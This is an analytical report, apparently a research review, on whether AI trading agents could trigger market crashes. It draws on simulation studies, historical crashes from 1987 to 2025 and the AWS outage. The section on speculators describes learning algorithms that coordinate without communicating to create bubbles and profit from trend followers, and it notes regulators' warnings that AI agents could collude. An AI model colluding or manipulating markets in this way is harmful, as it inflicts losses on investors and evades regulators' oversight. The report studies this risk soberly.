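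After this headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after large falls if its position was already losing money (in 89% of cases after a 6% fall). Gemini tended to buy after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

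The models also often sold in response to real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, and all three models sold everything each time they read a version of it. They differed more on a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, while Luna almost always held, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet mentioned "the President", but in only 28% with the original wording, "Barack Obama". Most of Gemini's other replies to the original wording mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Testing a model on a famous hoax can therefore make it look more careful than it would be with a new one.

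Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading with up to 800 agents and one stock, whose true value was $100. Each agent owned 300 shares and traded with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured for one of the models. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, the time a published trading agent took per round of reasoning. The agents acted at staggered times and placed each sale as a single order. The market also had value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Sales moved the price in proportion to their size, but by up to five times as much when the market was volatile.

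Ten minutes into the hour, the fake headline reached about 93% of the agents. In a market without agents, it lowered the price by only 0.1%. The table shows how often the price fell at least 5% below the true value, which Wang and Saxena counted as a flash crash.

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

Crash rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. But with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with investors who kept their shares.

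The simulated agents mostly used stored probabilities, so real models might have acted differently once prices started to move. To check this, Wang and Saxena had Luna make every agent's decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the stored probabilities.

### Selling together and selling in response

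The crash after the headline happened mainly because the agents reacted to it at the same time. Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone, yet 400 Luna agents lowered the price by an average of 9.6% after the headline, the same as 400 DeepSeek agents. DeepSeek's tendency to sell when the price falls made no difference, because the headline had already led nearly all of its agents to sell everything. The only important feedback was in the market itself, where volatility made each sale move the price further. Without that effect, 200 agents never caused a crash, although 400 always did.

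The agents also overreacted to accurate news. When the stock's true value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, depending on the model.

To study feedback between the agents, Wang and Saxena removed the headline and had an outside seller dump 220,000 shares in five minutes. This lowered the price by 9.2% in a market without agents, so any fall beyond that had to come from agents reacting to prices.

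| Agents in the market | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini | 10.8% |
| 200 DeepSeek | 13.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 17.3% |
| 800 DeepSeek | 23.7% |
| 400 DeepSeek, each with its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding every 2 minutes | 24.6% |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding every minute | 35.9% |

Faster agents made the crash worse because they sold while the outside seller was still active and before the value traders could absorb the earlier sales. Giving each agent its own cycle spread out the selling and roughly halved the extra fall. However, separate cycles prevented most crashes with 400 agents but hardly any with 600.

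DeepSeek agents could also turn a harmless sale into a crash. Without agents, a seller who spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the same sale caused a crash in 94% of runs. This result is less certain than the main crash result because each probability came from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the crash rate ranged from 40% to 100%. The crash also required a thin market. With twice as many value traders, adding 400 agents deepened the fall only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

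Luna's indifference to prices depends on its instructions. Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, including a retiree and a momentum trader, who buys when prices rise and sells when they fall. With this mix, 400 Luna agents deepened the outside crash to 12.7% and turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run. The personalities made the agents less alike but also introduced feedback.

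### Models that agree more as they improve

Ross and colleagues tested whether better models behave more alike, which matters if a synchronised response can crash a market. They used the same seven models and 64 trading scenarios with which they had measured shared errors, and calculated how closely the two models' errors were correlated in each of the 21 pairs. The correlation was higher in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Ability and shared company together explained 47% or 58% of the variation, depending on the test, but sharing a company made no detectable difference.

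That is suggestive, but the sample is small. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent. At most four pairs could have consisted of two models from the same company, which is too few to rule out a company effect. The models also ranged from a small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If weaker models give more erratic answers, the random variation alone would lower their measured agreement.

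Ross and colleagues then put AI traders in a market for a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and later fell to 90. Each AI trader saw the price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues tested three models separately and varied the share of traders that used each one.

The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable model, had the largest gap because it traded more cautiously when the price was wrong. The traders' agreement helped because the experiment had given them a good estimate of the true value, which real traders have to work out for themselves.

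In another version, every trader read eight false comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of the AI trades when the comments were neutral.

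This shows that shared information can turn a stabilising group of traders into a destabilising one. But the comments included an instruction, so the result may reflect obedience as much as poor judgement. It also isn't a runaway loop, because a trader who accepted the comments would value a $120 share at roughly $90 and would have no reason to keep selling below that price.

The experiments don't test the full argument that better models create riskier markets. Each market contained only one AI model, so Ross and colleagues never compared a market of capable, similar models with a market of weaker, more varied ones. Sonnet had the lowest accuracy under false comments, but a ranking of three models with three runs per setting is weak evidence.

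### AI advisers and 33 years of share prices

Kohli studied a slower kind of automation, software that manages ordinary people's savings. The simulated advisers follow fixed rules and contain no language model, but Kohli based the correlation between their views on measurements of real models. Half of the clients have a rule that reduces their shareholdings when the market becomes more volatile. Thirty percent of clients have a loss limit that halves their shareholdings after a 15% loss. The software checks these rules every day and trades at once. Clients also talk to their adviser more often after large market moves.

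Kohli simulated prices using the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 trading days so that bad days still cluster together. The simulation then adds the effect of the clients' trades on prices, which grows with the square root of trade size and is stronger in volatile markets.

The main outcome is the tail loss, which is the five-day fall in the stock index, caused by the clients' own trades, that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. The tail loss was 0.62% when AI-advised clients owned 1% of the market, 1.41% when they owned 5%, and 2.16% when they owned 15%. On average, it grew with the fraction of the market they owned raised to the power 0.47, so doubling the number of AI-advised clients increased the tail loss by about 39%. That is close to a square root, which isn't surprising, because Kohli assumed a square root for price impact.

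Kohli also compared these always-on advisers with software that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered days. The always-on advisers caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail loss, depending on how many people used them. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79 because there were only three runs, so the true ratio could be barely above 1 or well above 2. The two kinds of adviser also differ in several ways, including how quickly they trade and how they respond to anxious clients, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

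Concentrating clients among a few AI companies did not increase these losses. An adviser's opinions mostly move money from one share to another, so even identical opinions cause little net selling across the whole market. The index falls when everyone's risk rules reduce shareholdings at the same time. Concentration did increase losses when only one company's model made a mistake. Five days of unjustified pessimism caused a 1.05% fall if the faulty model served 80% of clients, but only 0.19% if it served 10%. If all the models made the same mistake, the fall was about 1.2% however the clients were distributed.

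Finally, Kohli replayed seven historical falls with AI-advised clients owning 10% of the market.

| Episode | Fall without AI-advised clients | Change in the fall (percentage points) | Largest price decline due to clients' trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | +2.5 | 5.6% |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | +1.1 | 3.5% |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 | 6.0% |
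| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 | 3.4% |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.9 | 3.1% |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | +8.6 | 9.4% |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 | 2.1% |

The advisers did the most damage in 2020, when prices fell quickly and many clients' risk rules triggered at about the same time. In the slower 2008 crisis, the advisers sold early, which brought part of the decline forward, and bought again as volatility eased but before the market reached its lowest point. This made the final low slightly shallower, although the clients' trades had lowered prices by as much as 6% earlier in the decline. The changes for 2018 and 2022 are within the margin of error.

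These replays can't show what would have happened. They treat the historical returns as fixed, so other investors don't respond to the advisers by buying cheap shares or selling before them. The historical prices also reflect any automated selling that took place at the time.

### Why only one market seems to have a threshold

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Wang and Saxena counted how often the price fell by at least 5%, while Kohli measured how large the falls were. A steady increase in the size of falls can look like a sudden jump when each outcome is recorded only as "crash" or "no crash".

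A short calculation shows this for the headline crash. If agents sell q shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy q shares a second, which happens at a gap of q/80 dollars. The outside seller sold 733 shares a second, which gives a gap of $9.17, almost exactly the 9.2% fall in the simulation. After the headline, 200 agents sell about 233 shares a second over four minutes, which gives a gap of $2.92. With 400 agents, the gap is $5.83.

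The simulated falls were deeper than that, because orders of 300 shares sometimes arrived close together and prices fell more easily when the market was volatile. But the owners' average loss still grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, from 5.2% with 400 agents to 10.5% with 800. The crash rate jumped between 100 and 300 agents because the typical fall passed 5% in that range, and this did not require any loop gain to reach 1.

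By the same standard, Kohli's replay of 2020 also contains a crash, since the clients' trades lowered prices by up to 9.4%. But its model moves forward one day at a time, and the two simulated markets differ in other ways that affect how suddenly losses grow.

| | Market with trading agents | Market with AI-advised clients |
|---|---|---|
| Size of sales | Whole position in one order | Usually part of a position |
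| Timing | Almost all within four minutes | Daily checks |
| Depth | One thinly traded stock | 20 large companies |
| Price impact | Proportional to sales | Square root of sales |

Wang and Saxena found that splitting each agent's sale into four orders over one cycle raised the number of agents needed to crash the market. With 200 agents, the market crashed in about 90% of runs when each agent sold in a single order, and in none when the sales were split. With 400 agents, it still crashed in every run despite the splitting.

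Separate decision cycles helped because the value traders can absorb a large sale if it arrives slowly enough. Most of Kohli's clients reach their loss limits at different times because they hold different proportions of shares. But their volatility rules are more closely synchronised, since the software uses the same market data for everyone.

**Depth.** In the original market, 300 agents own shares worth $9 million, and selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. Wang and Saxena found that in a market five times as deep, a crash after the headline required about five times as many agents. They compare these 1,500 agents with the more than 150,000 accounts at the broker Robinhood that use AI agents to trade. About 1% of those accounts would be enough, but they would all have to hold the same stock and respond like the same model. A crash in a heavily traded company's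 stock would require far more accounts.

To see how much the square root mattered, Kohli made price impact proportional instead and gave every client an automatic selling rule. The tail loss then rose from 3.1% at a 5% market share to 10.5% at a 20% share. This rise was much steeper than before, but still slightly less than proportional to market share.

Kohli attributes the missing threshold to the square root, but the market may not have a reachable threshold even without the square root. In Kohli's formula, the loop gain is proportional to the share of the market that AI-advised clients own. The estimated gain is 0.06 at a 20% share, so it would reach 1 only at an impossible share of 333%. However, the estimate averages over calm and turbulent days, and the gain could be much higher during a crash.

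The market in Ross and colleagues' study couldn't have shown a critical number of agents, because its price responds to the average order per trader. Doubling the number of identical traders therefore doesn't increase the pressure on the price.

Variants of the other two markets came closer to a true runaway collapse. Wang and Saxena gave their agents a stop-loss, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, and 400 of 450 shocks then cut the price by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. In Kohli's market, the collapse came when buyers pulled back especially sharply. Both collapses depended more on the market's mechanics, an automatic selling rule in one and a loss of buyers in the other, than on the AI's judgement.

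### Speculators that exploit trend followers

The traders in these simulations cause crashes without trying to profit from them, but a different kind of trading algorithm can learn to create a bubble because doing so is profitable. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which the speculators are algorithms that learn by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table of the expected profit from every action in every market situation and updates it after each trade. A more advanced version also accounts for how its current trades will affect later prices.

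If good news raises the value of a share, the planning algorithms buy aggressively at the same time and push the price above the share's new value. Trend followers respond to the rise by buying too, which lifts the price further. The algorithms then sell to them, and the price falls back to what the share is worth. The trend followers provide most of the reinforcing feedback, and the algorithms profit at their expense.

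Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, it is hard to punish a speculator who cheated. The algorithms nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using rules that depend on whether the price crosses certain levels. Goldstein explains that, in a simpler setting, such a crossing leads the other algorithms to trade aggressively, which makes cheating unprofitable. The algorithms would show neither the communication nor the intent that regulators usually look for as evidence of collusion.

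The planning algorithms settled on destabilising strategies when trend following was strong, so the result depends on how many real investors trade that way. Some of those investors may be AI agents. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated auction expected recent price changes to continue. Kohli cites a study in which language models' forecasts of share returns relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. But tripling this reliance did not increase the tail loss in Kohli's market, where the advisers' opinions have only a small influence on how much a client holds in shares.

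Trading habits also vary between simulations. Ouyang and Sui's traders tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, as many human investors do. The DeepSeek agents that sold once they were losing money did almost the opposite.

Goldstein argues that results from AI agents should carry over to real markets better than results from laboratory experiments with people, because the agents don't know whether they are in an experiment. This is reasonable for an algorithm that sees only prices and profits, but less convincing for language models, as Gemini's response to the words "Barack Obama" shows. Even for the simpler algorithms, the researchers had to choose how the other investors behave, and they have no data on which real traders use which algorithms.

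## Market crashes in which automated selling fed on itself

In four well-documented market crashes since 1987, automated selling lowered prices, and the lower prices triggered more selling. The programs mostly followed fixed rules written by people, and none was a language-model agent like those in the simulations.

| Date | What fell | Size of the fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1987 | The Dow Jones index of US shares | 22.6% in a day | More than half of the day's loss within two days, but no return to the August 1987 peak for two years |
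| 7–9 August 2007 | A simulated portfolio typical of quantitative funds, without borrowing | 6.7% in three days | Most of it on the fourth day |
| 6 May 2010 | The Dow | 9.2% below the previous close at its lowest | About two thirds by the end of the day |
| 10 October 2025 | Bitcoin | About 14% in a day | More than half within three days, then a deeper fall in November |

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

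Portfolio insurance was a service that sold shares for pension funds and other large investors as the market fell, to limit their losses to roughly a chosen amount. The insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

Ordinary bad news triggered the crash. Disappointing trade figures, rising interest rates and a tax proposal that would have discouraged takeovers helped to push US shares down by 10% in the three days before the weekend. A presidential commission under the investment banker Nicholas Brady later estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of assets. Under their rules, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. They started Monday with a backlog of about $8 billion, and other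 traders who expected those sales sold first.

The insurers sold about $6 billion on Monday. Their sales pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares, so other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. The fall in share prices triggered the insurers' selling rules again. Orders swamped the New York Stock Exchange and reports of trades ran up to two hours late, so many investors were selling without knowing the current price.

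On Tuesday morning, the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system, and companies announced that day that they would buy back their own shares. Prices rose on Tuesday and Wednesday but fell another 8% the following Monday.

Kohli's formula gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength. The insured portfolios made up 2% to 3% of a US market worth about $3 trillion. By the commission's rule of thumb, they had to sell 20% of their shares after a 10% fall, so ε was about 2. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, as in the earlier example, the loop gain was 0.2 to 0.3, and the loop would have made the initial fall 25% to 43% larger. For the gain to reach 1, the same sales would have had to lower prices three to five times as much.

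Automated selling may feed on itself when buyers are scarce. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) showed how investors can mistake rule-based selling for a sign that someone has bad news. They then lower their estimates of what shares are worth, so modest selling can cause a large fall in prices.

There are good reasons to doubt that portfolio insurance was the main cause of the October 1987 crash. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that month, although few of them had much computerised trading. Portfolio insurance could still have worsened the crash in the US, which could then have spread abroad. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash and found that portfolio insurance was only a small part of the selling that people had planned in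 advance. Many others had decided to sell if prices fell far enough, and a stop-loss rule like this contributes to the same feedback loop whether a person or a computer follows it.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to pick shares had their worst losses ever. The losses were nearly invisible from outside, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies ended the week higher than it began.

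The quantitative funds that lost money in August 2007 bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so a rise or fall in the whole market hardly affected them. Many of the models drew on the same research and data and had picked similar shares. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund or bank closed such a portfolio quickly, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgages. That lowered the prices of shares the other funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. As their losses grew, they had to cut their own positions to limit their borrowing, which spread the losses further.

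Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts, so they tested the idea by applying a simple strategy of this type to real share prices. It lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. With the borrowing they considered typical, each day's result was about four times as large, so a fund would have lost 25% by Thursday evening. A fund that kept all its positions would have ended Friday down 7%, while one that halved them on Thursday evening would have ended down 16%, and its sales would have added to everyone else's losses.

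It isn't clear what ended the selling. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into a Goldman fund that had lost about 30% in a week, but they announced this the following Monday, after prices had reversed. The sellers may have already sold all they planned to. No one has publicly confirmed who sold first, so the explanation rests on the pattern of prices.

The loop was also only partly automated. Models picked the shares, but managers and lenders often decided when to cut positions. Neither could see what other funds held, so they learned about the overlap only through their losses, over hours or days. Unlike in Kohli's simulation, more varied models would have helped here, because overlapping holdings connected the funds.

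### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US shares were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

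High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first built up a position of about 3,300 of the contracts. They then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, as the price fell by 3%. Soon they were mostly trading with one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

That trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded to volume. If each contract it sold led to n trades in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09n contracts. The loop gain, 0.09n, exceeds 1 when n is above about 11. The value of n that afternoon is unknown, but the program finished in about 20 minutes. A sale at least as large by the same company within the previous 12 months, made partly by hand and taking price and time into account, took more than five hours.

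At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares were still falling, because many trading firms' systems had stopped buying when prices moved too far. Some shares traded for a penny. By about 3 p.m., most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that were over 60% away from the earlier price, but sales at 40% below it were not cancelled.

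The exchange that runs the E-mini market disputed the importance of the selling program, pointing out that the program made more than half of its sales while prices were rising again. This is compatible with the official account, in which the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Those sales were still more than ten times the position that the high-frequency traders had been willing to hold.

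The role of high-frequency traders in the 2010 crash is hard to determine. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade and classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These traders did not start the crash, and their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. But that pattern was to trade in the direction of very recent price moves and hold only small positions, which can make a fall worse when a large seller is present. An earlier version of the study concluded that they had made the market more volatile that day. Estimating how much would require knowing who else would have bought if they had not been there.

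Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with using software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The official report had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but a 2017 study by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found it highly unlikely that they had caused the crash. Investigators had a record of every trade and still missed a possible contributor for years, and researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

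### Forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that day and bitcoin fell up to 14%, while some smaller cryptocurrencies briefly lost most of their value.

Borrowing was one reason for the difference. A trader on a cryptocurrency exchange might put up $1,000 to control $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software liquidates, or sells, the position shortly before that point. If the $1,000 controlled $20,000 of bitcoin, a 5% fall would be enough. The traders who borrowed most against their deposits are liquidated first, and those sales can lower the price enough to trigger the liquidation of traders who borrowed less. Portfolio insurers sold part of a portfolio and could fall days behind in their selling, but the exchange's software sells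 whole positions within seconds at any hour.

CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions and 1.6 million affected traders within a day. The $19 billion includes borrowed money, so the traders' own losses were much smaller. If they had all borrowed as in the example, they would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money. The count is also uncertain, because the largest exchange, Binance, published at most one liquidation per second.

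A second loop involved the assets that traders had pledged as security for their loans. One of these was USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the tokens at its own market price, so traders who had pledged them seemed to have too little security, and the software closed their positions. Binance later changed how it valued such assets and paid about $283 million in compensation.

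Some exchanges also closed the positions of traders who were winning. When a losing trader's money ran out, the software matched the trader's position with a profitable one on the other side and cancelled both. This weakened the loop by avoiding another sale on the open market, but it took away positions that some traders held as protection against losses elsewhere. It isn't clear how much this contributed to the recovery, compared with new buyers or a lack of borrowers left to liquidate. Much of the public evidence comes from exchanges with an interest in the answer.

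### Knight Capital, a large loss without a market-wide loop

Automated trading can cause very large losses without a feedback loop. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because of a mistake in a software update.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software switched it on. The old function split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the large order. But Knight had moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, so the function kept sending orders. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

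Knight's system lacked a balancing loop. Its orders moved the prices of some stocks by more than 10%, but other firms' programs did not respond with more and more similar orders. Knight's staff first made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The losses stopped when they stopped the faulty server. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within days, and a competitor took it over the next year.

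Without the trading records, the price moves in those stocks might have looked like a small flash crash, although the remedies are quite different. Better testing of software updates could have saved Knight, but it would not have helped the portfolio insurers of 1987, whose programs worked as intended.

### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents would face the parts of these loops that lie outside the trading programs. Borrowers must sell when their collateral falls short, similar portfolios lose money together, and buyers can disappear faster than sellers. An AI agent that manages a borrowed position can face a forced sale however good its judgement.

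Past crashes are a much weaker guide to how AI agents would decide. The Brady commission could work out the insurers' backlog because the insurers' rules set how much to sell for a given fall in prices. No such formula exists for a language model, and small changes to a prompt can alter its response, as in Wang and Saxena's tests with old hoaxes. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents are therefore more than a sophisticated version of algorithmic trading. On this view, people may be unable to interpret an agent's decision rule at all, while the agent can learn how people think and respond. A central bank would then find it harder to calm a market as the Federal Reserve did in 1987, because it could not anticipate how the agents would interpret its announcement.

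The contrast with older systems is easy to exaggerate, since the funds of 2007 each understood their own model but couldn't anticipate one another. Flexibility could also help, because an agent that recognised a forced sale could buy, whereas a portfolio insurance program had to sell. It is unclear whether enough agents would buy and have the money to do so.

### AI agents in live markets up to December 2026

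Investigators have not publicly traced any market crash to AI agents. In April 2026, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), stated that no harm had yet occurred in UK finance. This is weak evidence because software wrote the summary from a news story. A better reason to think AI agents have not caused a large crash is that few big firms let them trade alone.

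The best adoption figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). They were mostly used to advise human staff. At 46% of firms, agents could act within set rules, while 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for tasks such as executing trades or planned to within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

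These figures are self-reported by firms and leave out agents that customers run themselves, such as those on the more than 150,000 Robinhood accounts that Wang and Saxena mention. Firms can also share a weakness without giving AI control of trading. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important. A faulty update like Knight's, in a product that many banks use, could make all those banks respond at once.

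The Bank of England's assessment of current AI risk has hardly changed, but its warnings about the future have become more specific. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding, in which many traders act alike, as a potential risk. In April 2026, the policy committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that month that the Bank would test whether herding could amplify sell-offs, according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*.

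By June, Breeden was warning that trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She also thought it unrealistic to expect a human to check every action, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. By then, the Bank was studying herding with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

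In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had already said in 2024 that neural networks could learn to profit from making a shock worse (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). Goldstein, Dou and Ji's simulated speculators profited from bubbles, which makes Hall's 2024 claim more plausible but doesn't show that any real trading program has learned to do this.

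Later that month, the policy committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee added that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. These are expert judgements about how a risk might develop, and the Bank has not published an estimate of the loop gain that AI agents create in any market.

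Older forms of amplification continue. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts told the Bank that sales by such funds had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Spillovers to British bonds were limited. The funds of 2007 also borrowed money and held similar positions.

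### Few crashes and no count of near misses

Other episodes might belong with these four, such as the pound's fall of about 9% against the dollar within minutes in October 2016, but the list would still be short. The markets involved also differ too much for an average to be meaningful. For example, one loop took days in 2007, while another took seconds in 2010.

The lack of a crash caused by AI agents so far is weak evidence of safety. If the agents now in use caused a serious crash once every ten years on average, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through any one year without one. The record so far is not enough to distinguish that level of risk from one ten times lower, and it provides little evidence about markets in which agents control far more money.

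It might also be hard to tell whether AI agents caused a crash. Regulators could reconstruct the 2010 crash because records linked each trade to an account, but an account doesn't show whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model made the decision. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will still need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

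The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on large automated sales that didn't cause a crash, which researchers would need in order to estimate how often such sales do. The official report on the 2010 flash crash is a rare source of data on similar sales. In the year before the crash, traders had made only two single-day E-mini sales at least as large as the one that day. One was the five-hour sale by the same company, and neither caused a flash crash. Two cases are far too few to estimate a probability, and most markets have no public count of such sales.

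## Automated failures outside financial markets

Automated systems have also caused large losses outside finance. Three well-documented cases are a cloud computing outage in 2025, Zillow's losses on houses in 2021, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. A feedback loop explains much of the cloud outage. In the other two, the main problem was that software and its managers repeated the same kind of error many times before anyone stopped them. Only Zillow's system used machine learning, while the others followed fixed rules.

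### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region began to disrupt services, and full recovery took about 14 and a half hours. The outage took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing bug in the software that maintains the internet addresses of a database service. One program, running unusually late, replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no addresses. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers fixed it by hand, finishing 2 hours and 37 minutes after the fault began.

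The feedback loop started only when the database came back. Before a physical server can host new virtual machines, it needs a lease, a temporary registration with a management program. The program checks each server every few minutes to keep its lease alive. Those checks relied on the database, so many leases had expired during the fault, and the program now tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before the program could complete them, and the failed attempts added more work to the queue, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse".

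The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28, every server had a lease again, three hours after the original fault had been fixed.

A second loop formed in the health checks, which take faulty machines out of service. Because of a backlog of network updates, new machines went into service before their connections worked, so they alternately failed and passed their checks. This added load to the health-check system and slowed it, and the delays caused other software to take working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off these automatic removals at 9:36 a.m.

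### How an overload outlasts its cause

In a *metastable failure*, a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced a general framework for such failures. Brooker (2021) objected that the paper overstated its novelty, because the pattern was already well known in fields such as control systems and operations research. Engineers can test whether a failure is metastable, because fixing the original fault should not end it, whereas clearing the queue or cutting the load should. The lease failure at AWS met both conditions, although the only detailed evidence is the company's own account.

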